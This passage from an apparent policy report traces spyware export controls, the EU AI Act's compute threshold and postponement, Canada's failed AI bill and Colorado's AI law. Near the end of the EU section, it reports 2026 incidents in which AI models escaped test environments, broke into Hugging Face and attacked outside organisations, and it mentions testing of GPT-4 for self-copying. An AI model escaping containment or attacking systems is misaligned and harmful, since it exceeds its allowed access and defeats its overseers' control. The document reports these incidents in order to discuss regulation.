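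Commerce tried to calm people with a long list of questions and answers, which persuaded some. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) maintained that the draft put no restrictions on researching, developing or selling exploits. Bratus went through the answers one at a time and found contradictions. Under one answer, the definition excluded malware that merely leaves evidence of a break-in. But the usual way to leave such evidence is to make the flawed program open the Windows calculator, and that means running instructions from outside. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, British officials had dealt with this point by exempting calculator demonstrations in their guidance, which suggests that careful national rules could repair some of the damage.

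By the deadline of 20 July the department had received more than 260 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Most of the criticism was that the definition was too broad, that licensing would hold up legitimate work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Symantec, which then needed fewer than a dozen licences, estimated that it would need at least 1,000 new ones. Microsoft received over 1,000 reports of flaws a year and thought each might require three to five licences. The department had allowed 58 minutes to fill in an application, while Symantec expected to spend six months preparing one.

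These figures came from companies that wanted a weaker rule, and the subcommittees did not check them. The agreement among people with different interests is better evidence. Bratus had no products to export, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted less surveillance, and Schneck, speaking for a government department, told the subcommittees that the rule needed further review. Ann Ganzer, who had led the American delegation to Wassenaar, conceded that many of the comments were accurate.

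At the end of July the department promised to redraft the rule. The companies wanted more, because even a perfect American rule would not have helped VMware's researcher in Poland. In December 125 members of Congress wrote to the National Security Advisor, and the House hearing followed in January. At the end of February 2016 the executive branch conceded that the arrangement itself had to be renegotiated, according to SC Media's *Executive branch concedes Wassenaar Arrangement must be renegotiated, not revised*. The next day the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to some of the commenters that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software altogether, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*.

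### What the governments changed

Renegotiation required the consent of 40 other states, and 31 members had already applied the control. A State Department official, Vann Van Diepen, told the subcommittees that those members had done so for over a year "without apparent controversy". Mulholland thought this was because they had few security companies to harm, and Microsoft's witness said 81 percent of the world's security companies were in the United States. Still, there had been some harm abroad: Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers studied the rules, and an American company had pulled out of a long-established security conference in Japan.

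For the talks, the American delegation added technical experts from the security community, including Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how researchers report flaws to software makers.

The members made the first correction in December 2016. They removed the words "operation" and "communication with" and added "command and control", so that the text covered tools for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software. It is much easier to argue that this wording excludes a sandbox that only observes malware. Hinck describes the 2016 talks as a failure and dates the new phrase to 2017, as do American officials. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), from February, lists amendments to both entries, and a British official's slides from July, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), already include the new phrase.

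Two exemptions followed in December 2017, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for that month records where they were added. A note to the entry on software excluded products that only provide basic updates and upgrades. According to Hinck, the system's owner or operator must have authorised these updates and upgrades. The note covered many of the repairs that Bratus had worried about.

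The other exemption removed "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology. Researchers could now explain a flaw privately to the people able to fix it, and companies dealing with an attack could share what they knew across borders. Virus Bulletin welcomed the changes in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). It had feared that the old wording would also stop defenders from sharing the tools that criminals use to run networks of hijacked computers. Another note preserved each government's right to check that exporters were complying.

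The definition of intrusion software did not change, and the United States did not get the control on technology removed. Commercial penetration-testing software also stayed on the list. The British official's slides give it as an example of a controlled item, next to malware kits for the police. Private training courses do not clearly fit either exemption.

The US government then took almost four more years to publish its own rule, on 21 October 2021. Federal Register (2021) sets out a new exception that lets companies export the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes some destinations and restricts sales to certain governments. Companies also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. The 2013 definition lacked this test, which separates penetration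 testers from spies far better than any description of code could.

It also makes the rule harder to apply, because exporters have to find out about their customers. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and predicted that few transactions would benefit. The department had planned for the rule to take effect in January 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022) postponed it.

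### Whether earlier consultation would have saved the four years

The objections relied on what was already known in 2013. Sandboxes, penetration tests and private reports of flaws were routine by then, and Bratus could have written most of his comment before the governments agreed to the controls. Ganzer told the subcommittees that the United States would probably have negotiated differently with the information available in 2016.

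The government had consulted industry before the agreement and found no problems. The committees saw only the general idea of keeping spyware from dictators, to which few people would object. The problems were in the wording, including terms such as "communication", which critics could examine only in a finished text. Even comments on the text did not always help. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2014, and Bratus submitted some warning about the broad scope. The department still published a draft that was broader than Wassenaar's text.

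Wolf argued that the process was "working exactly as intended", because the department had suspected a mistake and published a draft to find out. His defence is fair, since the draft gave hundreds of people something specific to criticise, and the department's decision to wait meant that American companies never had to apply the 2013 wording at home. The government used this delay to learn, which it had failed to do with leaded petrol.

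This argument is a weaker defence of what happened at Wassenaar. Commerce could drop its own draft within weeks, but by then the United States had committed itself to the underlying text, and changing that took two annual meetings and the agreement of 41 governments. In Collingridge's terms, the text had become much harder to control in December 2013. If the governments had published the proposed wording a few months before they voted on it, critics could have responded to a specific text while it was still easier to change. There would still have been some delay, because the last four years of it came after the engineers had won most of their argument.

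### The effect on the spyware trade

The controls did not stop the sales that had prompted them. In July 2015 hackers published Hacking Team's internal emails. Cristin Goodwin, a Microsoft lawyer, told the House subcommittees that the emails showed the company had sold Ethiopia and Sudan software that the Italian government had licensed. The European Union's version of the control had taken effect only that January, so some of these sales probably came earlier. But Hinck reports that European companies were still being found to have sold surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators after that, and that this led the EU to start revising its export law.

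An export control requires a licence for sales but does not ban them, so its effect depends on whether officials refuse licences. Better wording would not have made the Italian government refuse one. The control did allow the government to withdraw Hacking Team's general licence, as it did in 2016, and the company then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. Individual cases like these cannot show how many sales the controls prevented.

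The American delay in controlling intrusion software probably did little harm to the people the controls were meant to protect, because the three companies that Wolf named were all European and the EU already had its control. The delay to the other control, on systems that monitor national networks, may have done more harm. These systems can pick out individuals from their messages and map whom they know. The proposal to control them drew far fewer comments, but Commerce had put both controls into a single draft in 2015, so this one also waited until 2021. Commerce could have split the draft and gone ahead with the part that few people disputed.

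At the hearing Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked why the government did not just sanction the offenders. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule, the Commerce Department did something similar by restricting American exports to the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group and three other companies. Naming a company avoids having to define spyware, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large AI developers avoids having to define a dangerous model. But the government first has to learn what the company has been selling and to whom, and in the Ethiopian case that information came from researchers at a Canadian university.

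## The EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 postponement

The European Union tried to cover almost every use of AI in a single statute, the AI Act, whereas the governments behind the spyware controls had to define only one kind of software. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls the Act the world's first comprehensive binding AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. On 27 July 2026, six days before many of its main duties were due to start, a second law postponed them.

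### The expert group and the consultation

The European Commission began by recruiting advisers. In its 2018 call for members, it planned a group of up to 30 and noted that their work would not be binding on it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that won one of the seats, reported 500 applications. In June the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

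Many of the experts were company staff. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists members from Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, BMW and the bank Santander. One member was Jakob Uszkoreit, a Google engineer who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network later used in ChatGPT. The group also included academic specialists in machine learning and a professor of philosophy and ethics, according to the law firm Cooley (2018).

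In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and good data management. The Commission later turned several of these into legal duties. In June 2019 the group added 33 policy recommendations, including a risk-based approach to regulation and a ban on mass scoring of citizens. The 2021 proposal contained versions of both. The group included an inventor of the transformer, but it did not single out general-purpose models for regulation.

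Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that industry had too much influence. He and a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando had drawn up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but other members insisted on softer language. The Commission later restored some outright bans in its proposal.

The Commission then held a public consultation in 2020 on a policy paper that contained no draft law. It received 1,215 replies, including 352 from companies and business associations and 152 from academic and research institutions. Of those who replied, 42 percent wanted a new legal framework, 33 percent thought existing law might need adapting, and 3 percent thought existing law was enough. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures are a poor guide to wider opinion. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, before becoming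 Commission president, so the consultation was mostly about what kind of law to write.

### Sorting AI by intended use

The proposal sorted AI systems by how dangerous their uses were. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including software for hiring, policing, education and credit decisions, and AI that controls the safety of products such as lifts and medical devices. It required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot. It placed no new requirements on most other software, such as spam filters. Colorado's AI act later included a similar high-risk category.

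Before selling a high-risk system, its maker (the "provider") would have to assess its risks, check its training data, document how it worked, and design it so that a person could oversee it. This approach came from EU product safety law, and it suited legislators who understood the harms better than the technology.

Legislators still needed a definition of AI, and the Commission's first attempt was too broad. It listed techniques, including "statistical approaches", that would have covered a lot of ordinary data analysis. Critics pointed this out as soon as the Commission published the draft, and the final Act instead defines AI mainly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

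The published proposal also had a larger gap. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of AI, told the Commission that the proposal neglected systems with no single purpose. As with the spyware controls, outsiders found the problem once they could read specific wording, but this time the wording was still only a proposal.

### What ChatGPT changed

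OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The same model could write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, so it was hard to place in a law that sorted systems by intended use.

Under the original proposal, a small company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen and a model it could not inspect, while OpenAI might have had no obligations. Legislators could instead have classed the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, but that would have burdened people who used it to write poems. OpenAI lobbied EU officials against this second approach in 2022.

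The Council, which represents the member governments, had been working on general-purpose AI since late 2021. Six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council adopted a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to such systems, once the Commission had worked out how. Negotiators therefore already knew that the original proposal had a gap on general-purpose AI, but after ChatGPT they could no longer treat it as minor. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a text with separate duties for the makers of "foundation models", large models that other products build on.

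The two institutions then had to agree. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had warned their governments that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American companies. After three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

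Under the deal, all providers of general-purpose models have duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a model is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, have further duties. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), they must evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Several of these duties are evidence-seeking rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues would pass first.

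*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses a hiring system to illustrate the difference between the two parts of the Act. The system is high-risk because of how an employer uses it, while the underlying model may pose systemic risks during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### The 10^25 threshold

Legislators had no accepted test for which models posed systemic risk, so they settled on a compute threshold. If a developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities".

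Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the Act's threshold of 10^25. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gets about 4 × 10^25 from a slightly lower token count. A model trained on the same text would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters.

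The estimate covers only the main training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the Act's preamble also counts the computation that developers use before release to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model. The American executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 in 2023 left it unclear how fine-tuning should be counted. The European count ends at release, so it leaves out the computation that a reasoning model uses each time it answers a question.

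A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the drafters thought this deadline reasonable because companies plan large training runs well in advance. The threshold creates only a presumption, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a provider can contest it with evidence about what the model can do.

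The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should do so for ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Such a model could be relevant to biological weapons however little computation it used.

Such exceptions may be rare in practice. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, has a small staff and must choose where to spend its time. The paper predicts that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the office a definite list to work from.

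### Why the number ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better training methods had been halving the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, 32 months after the December 2023 deal. If the halving continued at that rate, abilities that took 10^25 operations at the time of the deal would have taken about 6 × 10^23 by then. A developer could then build a model as capable as those the negotiators had in mind while staying well below the threshold.

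Companies have also spent more on training, which has pushed many more models over the Act's regulatory threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.

These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Someone worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, would lower it as training becomes more efficient. But as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Under that definition, a model can stop being high-impact because its rivals have improved, even though it is as dangerous as before. This favours raising the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models.

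France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, though agreement that the number is out of date leaves open what should replace it.

The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it, and can add other benchmarks. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it writes itself that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this kind of power because a full legislative procedure would be too slow.

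So far the power has made little difference. An internal note from early 2026, reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25. Dickinson and Frazier's complaint about compute thresholds therefore holds up here, although the reason is that the Commission has not used its power, rather than that nobody could amend the statute.

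### The engineers who write the standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are very general. For example, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how accurate hiring software has to be. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

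A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, is writing the standards. National standards organisations nominate the experts, who are mostly unpaid, so a large company can send an engineer to years of meetings much more easily than a university or a charity can. In early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and classed 55 percent of them as company staff or consultants. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but a company majority is plausible when the work is mostly unpaid.

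Company engineers are useful on such a committee because they know what a test costs and whether it works. It is less clear that they should decide how much risk the public should accept. *Bounding the Black Box* objects that no major AI law has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. If the legislature does not set an error rate for hiring software, the committee must set one or leave the choice to each company. Scherer wanted elected members to weigh values and specialists to handle the technical content, but the Act's requirement of "appropriate accuracy" leaves both tasks to the committee.

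In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline. It had started work before Parliament and the Council agreed on the law, so the text could still change. It also works by consensus, and it could not simply copy existing international standards, because most of them deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act deals with risks to other people. In October 2025, six months after the deadline, the first draft standard for the Act went out for public comment, and the standards bodies adopted emergency measures to shorten their procedures.

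### The code of practice

General-purpose models needed detailed rules sooner than a standard could be written, so the Act provided for a code of practice. The AI Office ran the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academic and non-profit researchers, to lead it. They included Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, including model developers, small companies, academics, safety specialists and copyright holders. Experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and many participants commented on each. Critics therefore had several chances to object before the wording became final.

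The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI missed its legal deadline, which *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives as 2 May 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, only about three weeks before the duties it covers began.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the leading developers had private workshops with the code's drafters, while most other participants could only send written comments and vote on questions in large online meetings. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made it optional for companies to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign because it thought the code went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

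Objections from both sides do not prove that the drafters found the right balance. The complaint about access deserves more weight than the one about overreach, because the code is voluntary and Meta could ignore it. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the code's purpose as helping providers meet "existing obligations" without adding new ones. A company that stays out still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

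Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The AI Office held technical discussions with them during the year before it could impose penalties. The drafters finished the code in about ten months, while the standards committee had not finished its work after more than two years. But the drafters had fewer companies to satisfy, and could start from safety policies that the leading ones had already published.

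### The Digital Omnibus

By mid-2025 companies were preparing for high-risk duties without the standards meant to explain them. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

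The Commission first proposed that the duties for high-risk AI start a set number of months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. This was a sunrise clause of the kind Dickinson and Frazier recommend. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which let companies plan and prevent a slow committee from deciding when the law begins. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

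*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the postponement: standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Starting on time would therefore have cost companies more than legislators had expected. The regulation also acknowledges that the original definition of a "safety component" was unclear enough to bring in AI that posed little danger, so the new one leaves out features that only serve comfort, convenience or efficiency. Engineers from product companies could have explained in 2021 that some of the software in a lift has nothing to do with stopping it from falling.

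More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package, which also included proposals to loosen data protection rules. Their most direct objection to the postponement is that people lose protections they were about to get. If a hiring program rejects someone in early 2027, that person can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the program's maker will not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data and human oversight.

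The delay may also last longer than 16 months for some products. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems put on the market before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that this exemption covers new units of an old model. Moving the date from 2026 to 2027 therefore extends the exemption to products released in those 16 months, and gives companies a reason to release products before the new date.

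The postponement also weakens the incentive to meet the next deadline. Companies supply many of the engineers on the standards committee, and its delay helped companies get the postponement. Nothing suggests that anyone held up the work deliberately. But companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing from it, and might reasonably spend less before December 2027.

The Council approved the amending law only on 29 June, and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the official text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. In the meantime, companies that wanted to comply with the AI Act had to prepare for duties that would probably, but not certainly, be postponed.

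The same regulation added a ban, effective December 2026, on marketing AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. The 2021 proposal had no such ban because these tools were not yet a widespread problem. Once they were, the legislature added this narrow rule against a well-understood harm within eight months of the Commission proposing the later regulation.

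### Whether the EU acted too early

A supporter of waiting could make a good case from this history. The 2021 proposal left out the technology that mattered most by the time the Act became law. The proposal also defined AI too broadly, and the final Act defined safety components too broadly. The Act's largest set of duties has already been delayed past its original starting date.

Ignorance of the technology explains only some of this. Employers were already using software to screen applicants in 2021, and its potential harms were well known. The high-risk duties were postponed because the legislature set a date before anyone had written the standards or set up the authorities. If it had passed the same Act two years later with the same timetable, the standards committee would very likely still have been late, because it could not finish its work without a final text. A later starting date,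 or a later date for the duties that depended most on standards, would have helped more than delaying the vote.

Waiting would have let the drafters plan for general-purpose models from the start, but it would also have delayed the rules for those models. The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission had first proposed it in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, then at the same pace it would have entered into force in August 2026, and the duties on general-purpose models would have started in August 2027. They actually started in August 2025, because negotiators could add them to a bill they were already negotiating.

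This comparison probably makes the Act look somewhat better than it should. A short law on general-purpose models alone might have passed much faster, as the Omnibus did. But by 2025 the Commission was trying to simplify digital rules, and several governments had already opposed binding duties for these models in 2023. A proposal that reached its final vote in 2026 might have left those duties out.

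The Omnibus left these duties unchanged, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that they continued to apply while the high-risk rules were postponed. The Omnibus also counts against the strongest version of the argument that statutes are hard to change. Within two years of the Act's entry into force, the EU had changed its dates, rewritten a definition and added a ban. In Collingridge's terms, control was moderately difficult. It may be harder when the regulated companies oppose a change, because they had asked for this one.

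The duties on general-purpose models were first tested in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and used them that month to demand information from leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

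Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Without the Act, the office would have had to accept whatever the companies chose to send.

It has had only a little help in understanding the replies. In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The same month the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent specialists to advise on enforcement (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel held a special meeting on the incidents in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories, including the computer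 scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a serious legal obstacle, which is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research.

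The exemption makes sense for hiring software, which harms nobody until an employer uses it, but less sense for a model that can break into other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. The negotiators could have learned about this danger in March 2023, nine months before the deal, when OpenAI published an account of independent researchers testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and acquire resources on its own.

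## Canada and Colorado, two broad AI measures that never took effect

The EU delayed part of its AI Act but kept the law. Canada and Colorado also tried to regulate AI across many uses, but neither measure took effect. Canada's bill died in January 2025 after two and a half years in Parliament. Colorado's legislature passed a statute in four weeks in 2024, failed twice to amend it, and replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

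### A Canadian bill without its main definition

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) reports that the government held no public consultation on the Act beforehand. About 580 people had attended consultations on digital policy in 2018, four years before any federal bill dealt with AI. The Act surprised even Canada's AI researchers and practitioners.

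The Act's main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems. Whoever was responsible for one would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, monitor the system, publish a plain description of it, and tell the minister if it was likely to cause serious harm. But the bill defined a high-impact system only as one that met criteria the government would set later by regulation, so a company selling hiring software could not have learned from the bill whether these duties applied to it. The government expected the first regulations about two years after Parliament passed the bill.

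Members of Parliament would have been voting for duties and heavy fines without knowing who would face them. A reasonable argument for leaving such details out of a statute is that governments can amend regulations faster. But deciding which uses of AI are dangerous enough to regulate is largely a question of values, the kind Scherer wanted elected members to settle.

The definite parts of the bill had faults too, because they covered both too much and too little. One objection, in a legal commentary published by Mondaq, is that the bill covered the most basic research, including work by university professors over whom the federal government may have no jurisdiction. It also exempted the government's own use of AI, although people cannot go elsewhere if the police or the immigration service treats them unfairly.

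Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that drafted the bill, is also responsible for making Canadian industry more competitive. The Act's commissioner would have worked under the department's minister, with only the powers the minister chose to delegate. Brandusescu and Sieber compare this to nuclear power, where agencies responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry regulated it badly.

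### The amendments and the witnesses

The House of Commons industry committee began its hearings in September 2023. At the first hearing, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a series of amendments without giving the committee the wording. Until the full text arrived about two months later, witnesses had to comment on a bill that the government had already promised to amend.

The amendments finally listed seven classes of high-impact uses: employment decisions, decisions about who gets a service, biometric identification, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. They also gave separate duties to the makers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months after the government introduced the bill, and divided other duties more clearly between the companies that develop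 a system and those that operate it.

Canada's drafters couldn't have been expected to foresee ChatGPT, but they didn't need new knowledge to list high-risk uses in the bill from the start. The EU's 2021 proposal had already named hiring, policing and access to services as high-risk. A similar list would have given critics something specific to discuss.

The witnesses disagreed about what to do. Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent AI researcher to appear, urged Parliament to pass a law quickly, even an imperfect one. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, objected that the bill left nearly everything important to regulations. Large American technology companies thought the new list was too broad. Brandusescu and Sieber report that many critics wanted Parliament to drop the AI part or separate it from the privacy bill. They also complain that neither the original bill nor the amendments protected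 workers.

After introducing the bill, the department consulted people in more than 300 invitation-only meetings, but only nine were with members of civil society. The counts don't show how many engineers took part, since a company or university could have sent some. They suggest that the department heard far less from people worried about AI's effects than from people with a stake in building or selling it.

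The committee began voting on the bill clause by clause in April 2024, starting with privacy, and never reached the AI part. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament. Prorogation ended the session and killed every government bill that had not passed, including this one.

### Narrower Canadian bills since 2025

Canada has not introduced another broad AI bill. In June 2026, Mark Carney's government instead published an AI strategy and introduced several narrower measures (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). One would require social media platforms to ban children under 16.

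Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would require companies that run chatbots to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). That was also true of the 2022 bill, but this time the public at least knows which products the law would cover. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor, told The Canadian Press that the government would have to go further to deal with chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026).

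A separate privacy bill, C-36, followed on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set higher standards for handling children's data, and address surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wanted to be "super careful" about surveillance pricing. The rules on it are unlikely to take effect before 2028 (The Canadian Press, *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026). If that is right, Canadians will have waited six years from the first AI bill for a rule on one of the better-understood uses of personal data.

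### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive AI law in any American state. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces it to a group of about 30 lawmakers from different states, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, had brought together. Its sponsors therefore had some time to study the subject, but the Colorado legislature had only four weeks between the bill's introduction on 10 April and the final vote on 8 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

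Businesses had a chance to comment but felt that the sponsors ignored them. Trade groups wrote in AFSA's joint *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that they had offered their expertise but the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto because nobody had first analysed which gaps existing law left. Both were trying to weaken or stop the bill, but the Chamber's complaint that it moved too fast is hard to dispute.

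Governor Jared Polis, who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, knew more about technology than most politicians. He signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations", warning that it created a "complex compliance regime" and might stifle innovation. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that he also hoped to start a national conversation about AI rules. The law would not take effect until February 2026, and Polis asked the legislature to amend it before then based on evidence.

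### A hiring tool under the 2024 law

The law covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. Its central duty required both developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as age.

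Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores them from 0 to 100. A Denver retailer with 400 employees buys it and interviews everyone who scores above 70. The tool has learned from past hiring records to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment. Women are more likely to have such gaps because they more often stop work to raise children. Of the 500 men and 500 women who apply, 200 men (40%) and 120 women (24%) score above 70.

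The software company, as the developer, would have had to tell the retailer the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limits, and how the company had tested it for discrimination. It would also have had to publish a summary of such systems on its website. If it later learned that the tool had discriminated, it would have had to inform the state attorney general and its customers within 90 days.

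The retailer, as the deployer, would have needed a written programme to manage the tool's risks. It would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool. In each assessment, the retailer would have had to describe the tool's purpose, data and performance, analyse whether using it created a risk of discrimination, and explain what it was doing about that risk. A careful retailer would have compared the pass rates for men and women and found the gap.

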